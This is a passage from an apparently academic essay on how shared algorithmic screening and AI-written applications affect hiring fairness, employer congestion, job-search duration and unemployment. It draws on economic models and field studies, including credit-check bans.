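The philosopher John Broome offers another reason to care about chances. As Hedden and Raghavan explain his view, when people have equal claims to something they cannot share, fairness requires giving them equal chances of getting it. If their claims are unequal, he favours a weighted lottery in which stronger claims bring better chances. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) build on this view in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, and point out that it is often unclear who deserves a scarce opportunity most.

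Hedden and Raghavan answer that some applicants usually have stronger claims to a job because they are better qualified, and that fairness may only require giving the job to the person with the strongest claim. They say that Broome finds the weighted lottery plausible but gives no argument for it. They also question whether a shared algorithm must give everyone a chance of either 0 or 1, since employers often experiment with their algorithms and the algorithms can include randomness. Separate algorithms that never vary would also fix every outcome in advance if the employers always hired in the same order.

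Even if Broome is right, a system that gives everyone some chance can be less fair than one that always picks the stronger applicant. Suppose two applicants should have chances of 90% and 10%. Always picking the stronger applicant puts each person's chance off by 10 percentage points, while a coin toss puts it off by 40. If the fair chances are 55% and 45%, always picking the stronger applicant is off by 45 points and a coin toss by only 5. The coin toss comes closer whenever the stronger applicant's fair chance is below 75%.

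Hedden and Raghavan's reply is therefore strongest when applicants clearly differ, and weakest for the many people who score close to a cutoff. Evidence could show how much those people really differ and how accurately the screen detects the differences, but it cannot settle whether the slightly better applicant should always get the job.

### The same people every year

Shared and separate rankings may lead to differences that build up over time and don't show in a single round of hiring. Suppose every job lasts a year and everyone then applies again. If a shared algorithm never changes its ranking, the same people will miss out every year. With separate rankings, someone else may get a job simply because employers hire in a different order.

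Hedden and Raghavan reply that any decent algorithm will respond to new qualifications and recent performance. A shared ranking may even respond to such changes more reliably. Suppose two employers each have one job to fill. One ranks three candidates A, B, C and the other ranks them C, B, A, so A and C get the jobs. If both rankings reverse the next year, A and C still get the jobs, and B misses out twice. If both employers had used the ranking A, B, C and then reversed it, C would have missed out in the first year and A in the second. But an applicant without a job has no recent performance to show, so the algorithm may have less basis for changing its assessment of people who missed out.

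Hedden and Raghavan also argue that separate evaluations could produce more long-term inequality because they are more accurate when taken together. In Peng and Garg's example with 25 firms, an applicant with a true value of 0.4 is almost certain to go without a job year after year under separate evaluations. Under a shared evaluation, the chance of going three years without a job is about 22% if the evaluation makes new errors each year, and 60%, the same as for a single year, if its errors never change. For a stronger applicant, with a true value of 0.6, those chances fall to about 6% and 40%, compared with at most 2% under separate evaluations.

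How long screening errors last is therefore crucial, and researchers could measure this by tracking the same applicants' applications and employment for several years. There is reason to expect some errors to last, since pymetrics reused applicants' game results and a language model may assess an unchanged résumé the same way each time. Even with such measurements, people could disagree about whether it is worse for the least productive applicants to be out of work for years or for errors to shift some of that unemployment to better applicants.

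## When employers pursue the same candidates

Employers can leave jobs empty even when there are enough good applicants and every score is accurate. An employer can hold only so many interviews, and an interview with someone who then takes a job elsewhere produces no hire. Economists call it congestion when several employers use up limited interviews or offers on the same candidates. A shared ranking makes congestion more likely because every employer starts from the same names. Hedden and Raghavan treat this as a small caveat. Whether they are right depends largely on whether employers can try again after losing a candidate and whether they know whom their competitors are interviewing.

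### Five firms with one interview each

Suppose five firms each have one job and time for one interview. They see the same five candidates, whose scores of 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.75 and 0.70 are their exact chances of passing an interview. Anyone who passes gets an offer, and a candidate with several offers picks one at random. Interview outcomes are perfectly correlated across firms, so a candidate would pass at all of them or none.

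If all five firms interview the top candidate, at most one can hire, and the expected number of hires is 0.9. If each firm interviews a different candidate, the expected number is the sum of the five candidates' chances, 4.0.

The second arrangement, in which firms spread out, is an equilibrium because no firm would gain by leaving it. The firm with the weakest candidate has a 0.70 chance of making a hire. If it interviewed the top candidate instead, it would compete with another firm for that person, and its chance would fall to half of 0.90, or 0.45. If interview outcomes were independent, its chance after switching would be 0.495, which is still below 0.70.

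The difficulty is deciding which firm interviews whom. The firms can divide the candidates in 120 ways, all of them equilibria, and every firm wants the top candidate. If each firm picked a candidate at random, some would choose the same person, and the expected number of hires would be about 2.7.

Firms acting in their own interest can also make too few hires. If the fifth candidate had only a 0.40 chance of passing, a firm would rather compete for the top candidate. Another firm would have hired the top candidate anyway, so that choice adds nothing to total hires, and the fifth candidate gets no interview.

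### A larger market with a common score

Baek and colleagues study the same problem with *N* firms and a very large pool of applicants. Every firm sees the same score *s* for an applicant, which is that person's chance of passing an interview. Each firm can interview at most a share *c* of the pool. It makes an offer to everyone who passes and values all hires equally. If *n* firms interview the same applicant, each firm's chance of hiring that person is

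*s*/*n* when interview outcomes are perfectly correlated, and

(1 − (1 − *s*)^*n*)/*n* when they are independent.

The researchers compare naive selection, in which every firm interviews the highest scorers, with equilibrium and with a centralised solution, in which a planner allocates all the interviews to maximise hires. The table shows the model's results for two firms and 1,000 applicants, with scores spread evenly from 0 to 1 and correlated interview outcomes.

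| Interviews per firm | Hires under naive selection | Hires in the worst equilibrium | Hires under a planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 180 | 320 | 320 |
| 350 | 289 | 406 | 455 |

With 200 interviews each, naive firms both interview everyone who scores above 0.8, whereas in equilibrium everyone above 0.6 gets exactly one interview. With 350 interviews each, the firms in the worst equilibrium both interview everyone above about 0.87, because a firm gains at least as much from competing for one of these people as from being the only firm to interview someone who scores 0.43. A planner would give those second interviews to people who score between 0.30 and 0.43, which would produce the extra 49 hires.

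A firm's best choice may look strange to applicants. In another equilibrium with 350 interviews, one firm interviews people who score from 0.40 to 0.55 or above 0.80, but skips those in between because its rival is interviewing them. An employer might find it hard to explain to someone who scored 0.70 why people with lower scores got interviews.

The number of interviews each applicant gets depends on how closely interview outcomes agree across firms. If outcomes are perfectly correlated, applicants with higher scores get more interviews. In one example, applicants who score between 0.2 and 0.4 get one interview, those who score between 0.4 and 0.6 get two, and so on. If outcomes are independent, nearly everyone who gets an interview gets about the same number. An applicant with a score of 0.5 and four interviews receives two offers on average, so each firm making an offer faces less competition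 than it would for a candidate certain to pass all four.

The gain from choosing strategically is largest when interviews are scarce. As *c* approaches zero, the ratio of equilibrium hires to naive hires approaches *N*. Naive firms then all interview the same few people, so together they hire about as many as a single firm would. In equilibrium, each firm can interview different candidates from near the top of the list.

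With very many firms, the ratio approaches 1/*c* if interview outcomes are independent, and 1/(*c*(2 − *c*)) if they are correlated and scores are spread evenly. Suppose outcomes are correlated and each firm interviews a tenth of the pool. Naive firms then hire 9.5% of applicants, however many firms there are, because they all interview the same tenth. In equilibrium the share approaches 50%, which is everyone who would pass, so the ratio is about 5.3.

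Baek and colleagues also prove that equilibrium becomes nearly as good as central planning when interviews are very scarce or there are very many firms. In every case they calculated for evenly spread scores, central planning produced less than 15% more hires than equilibrium.

Employers might respond to congestion by holding more interviews until they meet their hiring targets. Congestion then takes up recruiters' time instead of leaving jobs empty. In the model, naive firms need *N* times as many interviews as firms in equilibrium to make the same number of hires, as long as the target is not too high.

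Congestion also falls if applicants all prefer some firms to others. When interview outcomes are correlated, the less popular firms ignore anyone a popular firm is interviewing, because they would lose that person if that interview went well. In an example with independent outcomes, ten popular firms and five less popular ones, 61% of applicants find work, compared with 55% when all the firms are equally attractive.

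These results show how bad congestion could become, but naive selection is an extreme assumption because it requires employers to draw on the same applicants and use only the score. Most people in the pymetrics data applied only once, so few appeared in several employers' pools through that vendor. Employers also have other preferences. If one favours graduates of a nearby college and another favours people with retail experience, they will interview different people without trying to. The model is more realistic for settings like graduate recruitment, in which many similar employers receive applications from the same people in the same season.

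### Second attempts and pay

Baek and colleagues assume a single round of interviews and offers. Peng and Garg assume the opposite extreme, a stable matching, which employers could reach only after many rounds. Real hiring lies between the two.

In the five-firm example, allowing more rounds recovers all the hires lost to congestion but delays them. Every firm interviews the top candidate first, and those that fail to hire all move on to the next candidate. The expected number of hires is 1.75 after two rounds and 4.0 after five, the same as if the firms had spread out from the start. But the firms hold an average of 16.5 interviews instead of five, and the last firm to hire waits for up to five rounds.

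An employer may also give up before it runs out of applicants. In *Managing congestion in matching markets*, Arnosti, Johari and Kanoria model a market in which employers pay to screen applicants without knowing whether those applicants have already taken another job, and can make another offer if one is declined. If applying costs little and there are enough employers for most applicants to find work, many of the people employers screen are no longer available. The cost of screening them can cancel out the benefit of hiring, and some employers leave the market. Arnosti and colleagues cite Horton's finding from the online labour market oDesk that employers were much less likely to hire anyone after an invited worker turned them down, even though many other suitable workers were available.

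Pay could reduce congestion because employers competing for the best candidates may have to offer them more. In the five-firm example, suppose that every hire is worth the same to a firm and that the fifth candidate accepts the basic wage. If the first candidate cost an extra 22% of a hire's value, a firm would do equally well as the only one to interview the first or the only one to interview the fifth, since 0.90 × (1 − 0.22) is about 0.70. Smaller premiums for the second, third and fourth candidates would make all five equally attractive, so no firm would have a reason to insist on the first.

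Employers with fixed pay scales for entry-level jobs cannot adjust like this. In Arnosti and colleagues' model, pay is not negotiable either, but a platform can set one wage for the whole market. They find that the right wage can produce the same total benefit as any limit on applications, although a limit may be better for applicants.

### Less informative applications

Employers might also pursue the same candidates without sharing any software. *Can labor markets function in the age of AI?* (Ashlagi, Johari, Kleinberg and Murthy, 2026) studies how an employer responds when AI-written applications reveal less about the people who send them. A detailed Chinese-language account of the paper, *AI时代的劳动力市场，还能正常运转吗？* (冷眸, 2026), describes a model with one firm and one vacancy. The firm can see whether each applicant has work experience, but it must pay for a full assessment to learn whether an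 applicant suits the job. It cannot hire anyone it has not assessed. Experienced applicants suit the job better on average.

The firm estimates an applicant's suitability as

*κ*·*m* + (1 − *κ*)·*μ*,

where *m* is what the application suggests, *μ* is the average for people with the same experience, and *κ* is the weight that the firm gives to the application. Ashlagi and colleagues assume that wider use of AI makes applications less reliable, which lowers *κ*. They also assume that it makes applying cheaper and suitable people more costly to identify.

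Suppose *μ* is 0.5 for experienced people and −0.5 for beginners. A beginner sends an excellent application (*m* = 2), and an experienced applicant sends an average one (*m* = 0). At *κ* = 0.6, the beginner scores higher, 1.0 to 0.2. At *κ* = 0.1, the experienced applicant scores higher, 0.45 to −0.25. As applications become less reliable, beginners who suit the job lose more than any other group in the model, because they have no experience to make up for the lost information. The firm can even rate unsuitable applicants more highly than before, since a weak application counts less against them.

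The firm may also assess too few people, because it pays the full cost of an assessment but shares the benefit of a successful match with the applicant. Suppose that an assessment costs £3,000 and a good match is worth £10,000 to each side. The firm will assess only people with at least a 30% chance of being suitable, whereas counting both sides' benefits would lower the threshold to 15%. A beginner with a 20% chance gets no assessment, although the expected benefit to both sides is £4,000. As applications become almost uninformative, the firm may assess nobody, or only experienced people. Ashlagi and colleagues prove that the probability of such failures can approach 1, but only under specific conditions on costs and thresholds, so the result is not a forecast of how often they will happen.

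Their remedy is a cheap intermediate test, such as a work sample. If 80% of suitable people and 20% of unsuitable people pass it, a pass raises the beginner's chance of being suitable from 20% to 50%, which is enough to justify a full assessment. In this example, the firm gains if the test costs less than £640 per person.

The model has only one employer, so it cannot show congestion. But if many employers reacted to unreliable applications the same way, they would all favour people with experience, which every employer can read from a CV. Those people would receive more of the interviews, and employers with separate screens would increasingly compete for them. The assumption that assessment becomes more costly is the most debatable part of the argument, because employers also use AI to read applications. The assumption that applications become less reliable has some support. Cui, Dias and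 Ye, whose work 冷眸 also describes, found that a cover-letter tool made letters more tailored and increased callbacks, but made tailoring a poorer guide to an applicant's suitability.

### Showing employers where competition is lower

In the model of Baek and colleagues, an employer knows every applicant's score but not how many rivals are interviewing that person. It could try to work this out from its own hiring record, but it would need a lot of data. Suppose competition gives it a 10% chance of making a hire per interview in one group of applicants and a 15% chance in another. It would need 80 interviews from each group to be 80% sure of identifying the better one, and 254 from each to be 95% sure. Even with chances of 50% and 70%, it would need 24 from each to be 90% sure. These calculations assume that competitors don't change their behaviour in the meantime, but several employers running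 such experiments at once would distort one another's results.

Baek and colleagues therefore recommend that hiring platforms tell employers how many others are interviewing each candidate. But if a platform told the five firms at the same moment that all of them wanted the first candidate and none wanted the second, they might all switch to the second. In one of the researchers' proofs, when interviews are scarce, firms reach equilibrium by choosing one after another, each knowing what earlier firms have chosen. A live count could work similarly if employers book interviews at different times.

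The nearest field evidence comes from online marketplaces for freelance work. *Costly Capacity Signaling Increases Matching Efficiency* (Filippas, Horton and colleagues, 2025) studied an "available now" badge that workers could rent for about 30 cents a week. The platform randomly chose which of 84,425 employers could see the badges. Employers who could see them sent 9.71% more invitations to workers with badges and agreed to 2.63% more contracts overall. Workers without badges did not lose contracts as a group, because these employers sent more invitations in total.

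The price seems to have kept the badge informative. The same marketplace had long let workers state their availability for free. When it introduced this feature, 45% of workers said they were available for more than 30 hours a week. By the time of the badge experiment, almost 89% said so, and these workers were no more likely to accept an invitation than those who said they were available "as needed". Workers like getting invitations even when they are too busy to accept, so they have little reason to report honestly. A hiring platform that counts interviews itself would avoid this problem.

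Directing employers' attention to particular workers can also reduce hiring. *How Do Intermediaries Shape Labor Market Efficiency?* (Haanwinckel, Sahni and Waisman, 2025) reports an experiment in which a platform randomly showed some of 465,000 employers advertisements for workers with a paid premium membership. These employers hired fewer of the other workers and too few additional premium members to make up the difference, so overall hiring fell by 0.9%. This looks like the congestion that a shared ranking might cause, but Haanwinckel and colleagues think the promoted workers were also less likely to be good matches. In another experiment, reported in *Advertising as Coordination* (Filippas, Horton and Urraca, 2023), workers bought the advertisements themselves, and total transactions rose. Those who advertised had more capacity to take on work. The effect of promotion therefore seems to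 depend on whether it leads employers to workers who are available and suitable.

Platforms can give applicants similar information. Filippas and colleagues cite an experiment by Bhole, Fradkin and Horton (2021) in which showing how many people had applied for each job led people to apply for jobs with fewer applicants and increased the total number of applications.

### Limiting applications

A platform can also reduce congestion by limiting how many applications each person sends, so that fewer employers compete for the same person. In the model of Arnosti and colleagues, a limit can make employers much better off when many of the people they screen have already found work, and it can help applicants too. Employers in this model can keep making offers until somebody accepts, so the limit slightly reduces the number of matches, and its main benefit is less wasted effort.

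Horton, Vasserman and Watt (2024), in *Reducing congestion in labor markets*, tested a limit on applications per job in an online labour market. Employers could remove it with one click. Jobs with the limit received 11% fewer applications, with no discernible effect on the chance of a hire or the quality of the match. The limit therefore saved applicants' time without apparent harm to employers.

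If every employer rejects half its applicants, limiting each person to four applications instead of ten raises the share rejected everywhere from 0.1% to 6.25% when employers screen independently, but leaves it at 50% when they all share one screen. A strict limit would therefore remove much of the protection that varied screening gives to people whom one employer misjudges.

Charging for applications has a similar purpose. Upwork, the marketplace formed by the merger of oDesk and Elance, replaced its old limits with a system in which freelancers pay to apply. *Evaluating the Efficacy of Application Costs for Managing Congestion* reports that when a large online labour market introduced application costs, workers applied for fewer jobs, chose them more carefully and put more effort into standing out, and matching improved. But workers also applied more often for jobs that required familiar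 skills and less often to employers who were in other time zones or spoke another language. This caution could make it harder for them to move into new kinds of work.

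## Unemployment duration and matching efficiency in search models

Most models of shared screening cover a single round of hiring, after which a person either has a job or does not. Search models follow people from month to month, so they can show how screening affects the length of unemployment as well as the number of people unemployed.

### Separations, vacancies and job finding

The standard version is the Diamond-Mortensen-Pissarides model, which economists named after its creators. Each month a share *δ* of employed people lose or leave their jobs, and unemployed people find work at a rate *f*. Unemployment settles at the level where equal numbers of people enter and leave it. If *u* is the share of workers who are unemployed, this means that *δ*(1 − *u*) = *f*·*u*, or

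*u* = *δ* / (*δ* + *f*).

If *δ* is 0.02 and *f* is 0.40, unemployment is 4.8%.

The job-finding rate depends on how many vacancies employers open. A vacancy costs an employer *c* a month until someone takes the job. If employers fill vacancies at a monthly rate *q*, a vacancy on average stays open for 1/*q* months and costs *c*/*q*. Each extra vacancy makes the others harder to fill, which raises this cost, so employers keep opening vacancies until it equals the profit they expect from a filled job.

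A loss of matching efficiency, the factor *A* in the matching function, reduces hiring further when employers can adjust the number of vacancies. In the earlier example, with 100 job seekers and 64 vacancies, a 10% fall in *A* cut hires by 10%. But vacancies would also take longer to fill, so employers would open fewer of them. If the profit from a filled job stays the same, the job-finding rate falls by 19%, from 0.40 to 0.324, and unemployment rises from 4.8% to 5.8%. The fall in the job-finding rate is somewhat smaller in the full model, because people who expect a longer search accept lower wages, which makes jobs more profitable.

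### Fast and slow job seekers

The standard model treats all job seekers alike. If everyone who starts looking finds work at a rate of 0.25 a month, the average search lasts 4 months. If instead half find work at 0.40 a month and half at 0.10, the average rate among new job seekers is still 0.25, but the average search lasts 6.25 months, with 2.5 months for the faster group and 10 for the slower group. Because the slower group stays unemployed for longer, it makes up 80% of the unemployed at any time, and the average job-finding rate among all the unemployed falls to 0.16.

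Official statistics would show an even bigger increase in average duration, from 4 months to 8.5. They usually measure how long unemployed people have been looking so far, and a long search is more likely than a short one to be under way when a survey takes place.

This comparison holds fixed the average rate at which new job seekers find work, which may not be realistic. If employers would fill the same number of jobs regardless, as the fixed-positions reply assumes, the average search would stay at 4 months. If one group then found work four times as fast as the other, their searches would average 1.6 and 6.4 months. Persistent differences always make some people's searches longer than others', but they lengthen the average search only if they add more time to the slower group's searches than they save the faster group.

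### Cheaper applications and choosier employers

Unemployed Americans in the late 2010s had been looking for work for 5.3 months on average, up from 3.2 months in the 1990s, even though vacancies were plentiful. Bagga and Mann (2026), in *Job Search Technology, Selection, and Hiring*, attribute much of this increase to applying for jobs becoming easier. The share of unemployed people who looked for work online rose from about 40% in 1998 to more than 70% by the mid-2010s. Human-resources specialists, whose work includes screening applicants, grew from 4% of jobs in business and financial operations in 1998 to nearly 9% in 2024. Matching efficiency fell most in industries that advertise a large share of their jobs online.

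Bagga and Mann make three changes to the standard model. Workers who come across a vacancy decide whether applying is worth the cost, which varies from one vacancy to the next. Workers also have permanently high or low productivity, and an employer can pay to find out which an applicant has. Finally, employers pay a one-off cost to create a vacancy instead of a monthly cost to keep it open.

The one-off cost of creating a vacancy gives employers a reason to be selective. In the standard model, competition between employers drives the value of an open vacancy to zero, so an employer hires anyone who would bring in any profit. In Bagga and Mann's model, an open vacancy is worth what it cost to create. An employer that hires a poor worker gives up the chance to fill the vacancy with a better one, so it accepts an unscreened applicant only if the expected profit is at least as high as the value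 of waiting.

When applying becomes easier, both types of worker apply more often. Everyone would find work sooner if employers kept their standards the same. But with more applicants, employers gain more from waiting, so they turn away more unscreened applicants. This hurts low-productivity workers most because they get jobs only from employers that hire without screening.

When Bagga and Mann fit their model to American data, low-productivity workers make up 19% of the workforce. Between the late 1990s and the late 2010s, these workers' applications rise from about four a month to nearly nine, but their job-finding rate falls from 0.20 to 0.13 and their average search lengthens from 5 months to 8. High-productivity workers also double their applications, and they still find work in about a month. The table compares the model's overall results with the data.

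| Change from 1998–2000 to 2017–19 | Model | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Job-finding rate | −20% | −27% |
| Average time unemployed so far | +73% | +71% |
| Rate at which employers fill vacancies | −22% | −20% |
| Matching efficiency | −21% | −25% |

The fit is impressive because only the ease of applying changes between the two periods. Bagga and Mann set that change to match the growth in applications and chose most of the other parameters to match the 1990s. But they had no figures on applications for the 1990s, so they used a survey from 1979–80 instead. If applications had already increased by the late 1990s, the model overstates the later change and its effects. The job-finding rate in the table includes everyone who leaves unemployment, even people who give up looking. The share of unemployed people who moved into a job each month fell less than that rate, from nearly 32% before 2000 to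 27% in the late 2010s.

The model fits the unemployment rate less well. Its parameters imply a rise from about 5.6% to 7.0%, but the actual rate fell from 4.1% in the first period to 3.8% in the second. Something outside the model must have offset the longer searches, perhaps a fall in the number of people losing or leaving jobs, which the model holds constant.

Bagga and Mann also assume that workers come across vacancies at random. *Application Flows*, a study of an online job platform, finds that applications are spread much too unevenly across postings for this to be true. Almost half go to jobs posted in the previous 48 hours, and half of all postings last a week or less. Bagga and Mann's figures show that vacancies now take more than a month to produce a hire, so many employers may collect a batch of applications and compare them, whereas employers in the model judge one applicant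 at a time.

Differences in how many applications people send can lower matching efficiency even if employers do not become more selective. In Angelis and Bramoullé's model, employers offer each vacancy to one randomly chosen applicant. Hires fall when some people apply much more than others, because more offers go to people who already have one. More applications can therefore lead to fewer hires if much of the increase comes from the people who already apply most.

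### AI-written applications

Bagga and Mann use the same model to estimate the effect of language models on job search. AI makes applying easier, and they set the size of this change to match a report by Greenhouse, a recruiting-software company, that applications per job have roughly doubled since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. AI also makes applications less informative. Bagga and Mann use an experiment by Cowgill and colleagues to estimate that employers' screening accuracy, measured as its advantage over guessing, has fallen by 6.5%.

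| Change from 2017–19 to 2024–25 | Cheaper applications | Weaker signals | Both | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job-finding rate | −10.6% | +5.6% | −5.6% | −12.3% |
| Average time unemployed so far | +31.9% | −12.7% | +15.2% | +5.1% |
| Matching efficiency | −8.1% | +3.9% | −4.5% | −3.6% |

Weaker signals offset about half the effect of easier applications because employers gain less from waiting when they cannot reliably recognise a better applicant. The model gets the direction of all three changes right, but it predicts only about half the fall in job finding and three times the actual rise in duration. The period also includes the pandemic, so the data cannot show how much of either change AI caused.

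The estimate leaves out AI screening. There are few reliable figures on the cost of screening, so Bagga and Mann assume it has not changed. They prove, however, that a lower cost of screening affects job finding in the same direction as a lower cost of applying. Under their parameters, cutting the cost of screening by only about 14% would have the same effect on job finding as the assumed fall of about 90% in the cost of applying. The 14% figure depends heavily on their estimate of how much screening costs vary, and their proof covers only sufficiently small changes. Even so, AI screening could affect the length of searches more than AI-written applications do.

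The best evidence that AI has weakened applications as a signal comes from Freelancer.com. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, measured how closely programmers on the site tailored their proposals to each job. Before language models became common, a proposal that was one standard deviation more tailored raised a worker's chance of being hired as much as bidding $26 less, on jobs with bids from $30 to $250. Tailored proposals took more effort, and that effort predicted whether the worker would complete the job successfully. After language models became common, employers' willingness to pay for tailoring fell sharply, and tailoring no longer predicted success. Among proposals written with the platform's own AI tool, the more tailored ones took less effort.

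Galdin and Silbert then simulated the market as it was before language models, except that employers could learn nothing from written proposals. Employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Wages fell by 5%, partly because able workers tended to ask for more and could no longer show that they were worth it. Employers gained less than 1% overall, because they saved slightly more on wages than they lost by hiring less able workers.

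Weaker signals therefore help less able workers in both studies, but they lower hires per job by 1.5% in Galdin and Silbert's simulation and raise the job-finding rate in Bagga and Mann's model. The difference in total hiring depends on what employers do when they cannot tell applicants apart. Bagga and Mann's employers become more willing to hire someone they are unsure about. Other employers may leave the job open, as the firm in Ashlagi and colleagues' model does when assessing applicants costs too much.

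### Screening for fit with a particular job

More applications don't necessarily lengthen job searches if employers look for different things. *Job Applications and Labour Market Flows* (Birinci, See and Wee, 2021) models a worker's suitability as a separate draw for each application, so someone who suits one job badly may suit the next one well. Employers can pay to learn how well their applicants fit the job, and they gain more from doing so when they have more applicants, because at least one is then more likely to be a good match.

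The median number of applications that unemployed Americans sent per month rose from 2.7 in 1979–80 to 6 in 2013–17. When Birinci and colleagues raise the number of applications in their model, the separation rate falls by 20%, about a third of the actual decline, because better-matched workers stay in their jobs longer. The job-finding rate falls by only 5% because people apply to more jobs, although each application is less likely to produce an offer and people with several offers turn more of them down. With the rates from the standard model above, these two changes would lower unemployment from 4.8% to about 4.0%.

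The two papers also start from different readings of American data. Birinci and colleagues compare 1976–85 with 2010–19 and find little change in the rate at which people leave unemployment. Bagga and Mann compare two periods of low unemployment, about 20 years apart, and find a clear fall in that rate. Both kinds of screening probably happen, and their effects could explain why searches became longer while unemployment did not rise. The effect of a shared screening tool depends on which kind it does more of. Software that compares a résumé with each job description measures fit to some extent, whereas an applicant's general score for reliability or communication is the same for every job.

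### A shared score as a lasting trait

In Bagga and Mann's model, low-productivity workers search for longer because every employer that screens them gets the same result. A shared screen that wrongly gives an able applicant a low score should have a similar effect, because the applicant would keep failing at every employer that uses it. This is an inference from the models, and neither Bagga and Mann nor Birinci and colleagues test it.

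A score also lasts only as long as the data and the model behind it. In the earlier example, one group finds work at a rate of 0.40 a month and the other at 0.10. If a person's score decides their group, and everyone still looking gets a new random score each month, the average search lasts 4.2 months. It lasts 5.5 months if scores change only every 330 days, the period for which pymetrics kept its game results, and 6.25 months if they never change. A score that lasts less than a year can therefore cause most of the delay that a permanent one would.

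Two other differences should make a shared error less harmful than a lack of ability. Applicants can look for employers that use other screens, although they may not know which ones do. Employers also gain less from waiting for an applicant with a good score if the score is unreliable. In Bagga and Mann's model, they gain a lot by waiting because a high-productivity worker produces more than nine times as much as a low-productivity one, but they would have little reason to leave a job open if they knew the score was mostly noise.

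*The Algorithmic Barrier* (2026) attributes long unemployment spells in the United States partly to keyword filters that reject qualified people because of how they describe their experience. In a small simulation, software that compared meanings instead of exact words accepted some of these people, but it also accepted more unsuitable ones. The simulation shows how a filter can reject qualified people, but not whether they stay unemployed or whether total unemployment rises.

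### Credit checks as a shared screen

Credit reports are the closest case economists have studied to a single signal used by many employers. The three largest American credit agencies sell reports to employers, and 60% of human-resources representatives in a 2009 survey said their companies checked applicants' credit. Critics of the practice fear a poverty trap in which bad credit keeps people from getting the jobs they need to repair their credit.

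Corbae and Glover (2024), in *Employer Credit Checks*, build this trap into a search model. In the model, patient workers are more likely to repay debts and to put effort into their work. Employers and lenders cannot see who is patient, but they all see the same score, the probability that a person is patient given their repayment record. Employers expect more profit from workers with high scores, so they open more vacancies for them, and those workers find jobs sooner.

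In the model, one default cuts a typical employed person's score from 0.86 to 0.09, because patient people seldom default. The damage can last, as repaying a loan raises the score only slightly when almost everyone repays. Unemployed people cannot borrow, so they cannot rebuild their score until they find work.

Corbae and Glover measure the trap by comparing how long productive workers search for a job with how long they would search if employers could see their productivity directly. The search is only one day longer for the median productive job seeker, but nearly 13 days longer for those in the lowest tenth of credit scores and almost a month longer for those in the lowest hundredth. The table shows monthly job-finding rates with credit checks, under a ban, and with full information.

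| | Credit checks allowed | Credit checks banned | Employers see productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | 49.1% | 46.8% | 52.3% |
| Less productive workers | 38.8% | 46.8% | 32.2% |
| All workers | 45.0% | 46.8% | 45.3% |

A ban removes the trap, but productive workers search about two days longer on average because employers can no longer tell most of them from less productive workers. Less productive workers' searches are 13 days shorter. Corbae and Glover say that a ban reduces "matching efficiency", meaning that it moves job-finding rates further from those in the last column. The average job-finding rate rises in the long run, partly because people with good scores can no longer use them to bargain for higher wages, which makes hiring them more profitable.

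Employers would not give up credit checks voluntarily. Even if every other employer ignored credit scores, a single employer could raise its profits by considering only people with good scores. This incentive resembles the one to adopt a shared ranking in Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, although credit scores improve sorting even when every employer uses them.

The comparison with AI screening is imperfect. In this model, exactly 30% of people with a score of 0.3 are productive, so employers that rely on the score are right on average. A hiring model that systematically underrates some group would create the same trap with less offsetting benefit. But people can rewrite a résumé more easily than they can repair their credit.

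### What happened when states banned credit checks

Eleven American states had restricted employers' credit checks by 2018, which allowed economists to measure the effect of removing a signal that many employers share. Friedberg, Hynes and Pattison (2021), in *Who Benefits from Bans on Employers’ Credit Checks?*, found that bans raised job-finding rates among financially distressed job seekers by about 28%. Those who found work also kept their jobs longer, which suggests that credit checks had kept some suitable people out of stable jobs. The change among other job seekers was small and not statistically significant, though the researchers could not rule out some harm.

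Corbae and Glover chose one of their model's parameters to match this result, so their similar figure for people with low scores is not independent support. The model's prediction for vacancies is better evidence, because they did not fit the model to that result. Cortés, Glover and Tasci (2020), in *The Unintended Consequences of Employer Credit Check Bans for Labor Markets*, estimated that vacancies fell by 5.5% in occupations covered by the bans, compared with exempt ones. The model predicts a fall of 4.1% in the short run, before wages adjust. The estimated fall was smaller in occupations where employers had other common signals to rely on, which suggests that credit reports had told them something useful.

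*No More Credit Score* found that employers turned to other signals after a ban on credit checks, asking for more education and experience in job advertisements. Employment rose in the neighbourhoods with the lowest credit scores, but outcomes became relatively worse for people with mid-to-low scores, those under 22 and Black workers. Bartik and Nelson, whose abstract appears in Public Citizen's *The racial effects of pre-employment credit screening*, found that bans reduced Black job seekers' chances of finding work by roughly 7% to 15% and increased the rate at which Black workers later left or lost their jobs.

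These losses are striking because many supporters of the bans expected them to help Black applicants. An employer that can no longer see an applicant's record may rely more on beliefs about the applicant's group, or on qualifications that the group is less likely to have. *Search, Screening, and Sorting* (2026) argues that employers may also discourage some people from applying when screening becomes harder, and applies this argument to "Ban the Box" laws, which limit early questions about criminal records. Removing a shared screen can therefore help the people it rejected most often but hurt others, depending on what employers use instead.

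### How employers read a long search

Employers rarely see an applicant's past rejections, but they can see how long ago the last job ended. Duration dependence is a fall in people's chances of finding work as their unemployment lengthens. Some of this fall occurs only because the mix of people still looking changes. In the example with rates of 0.40 and 0.10, the average job-finding rate of people who started looking at the same time falls from 0.25 to 0.14 after six months. Nobody's own rate has changed, but 86% of those still unemployed now belong to the slower group.

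True duration dependence means that a person's own chances of finding a job fall the longer they are unemployed. Employers can cause it by treating a long search as a bad sign. In Ben Lockwood's 1991 model, employers test applicants before hiring them. Someone who has been unemployed for a long time has probably failed other employers' tests, so a new employer expects less of that person. As Bagga and Mann explain, Jarosch and Pilossoph also studied employers that can see how long applicants have been out of work.

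Bagga and Mann leave duration dependence out of their model, in which employers cannot see anyone's history. They cite Kroft and colleagues' finding that changes in the make-up of the workforce did little to lengthen job searches after the Great Recession. In their own analysis of two generations of workers, Bagga and Mann find no sign that duration dependence has become stronger, so it probably does not explain the long rise in unemployment duration. It could still make individual searches longer.

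Shared screening changes what a long search reveals. Suppose that half of all applicants are good and half are bad, and that a screen rejects 20% of the good ones and 60% of the bad ones. After one rejection, an applicant has a 25% chance of being good. After *n* independent rejections, the chance is

0.2^*n* / (0.2^*n* + 0.6^*n*),

which is 3.6% when *n* is three. But if three employers use the same screen and it gives each of them the same result, the second and third rejections add no information, and the chance is still 25%.

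An employer that mistakes three rejections from one shared screen for three independent judgments would badly underrate the applicant, and it would meet many such applicants. Out of 100 applicants, about 11 would fail three independent screens, and probably none of them would be good. If three employers shared one screen, 40 would fail, including ten good ones. An employer that made this mistake and assessed only people with at least a 10% chance of being good would ignore all 40, even if it had never used the shared screen itself. One mistaken score could therefore lengthen a worker's search by excluding them even from employers that have other ways of judging applicants.

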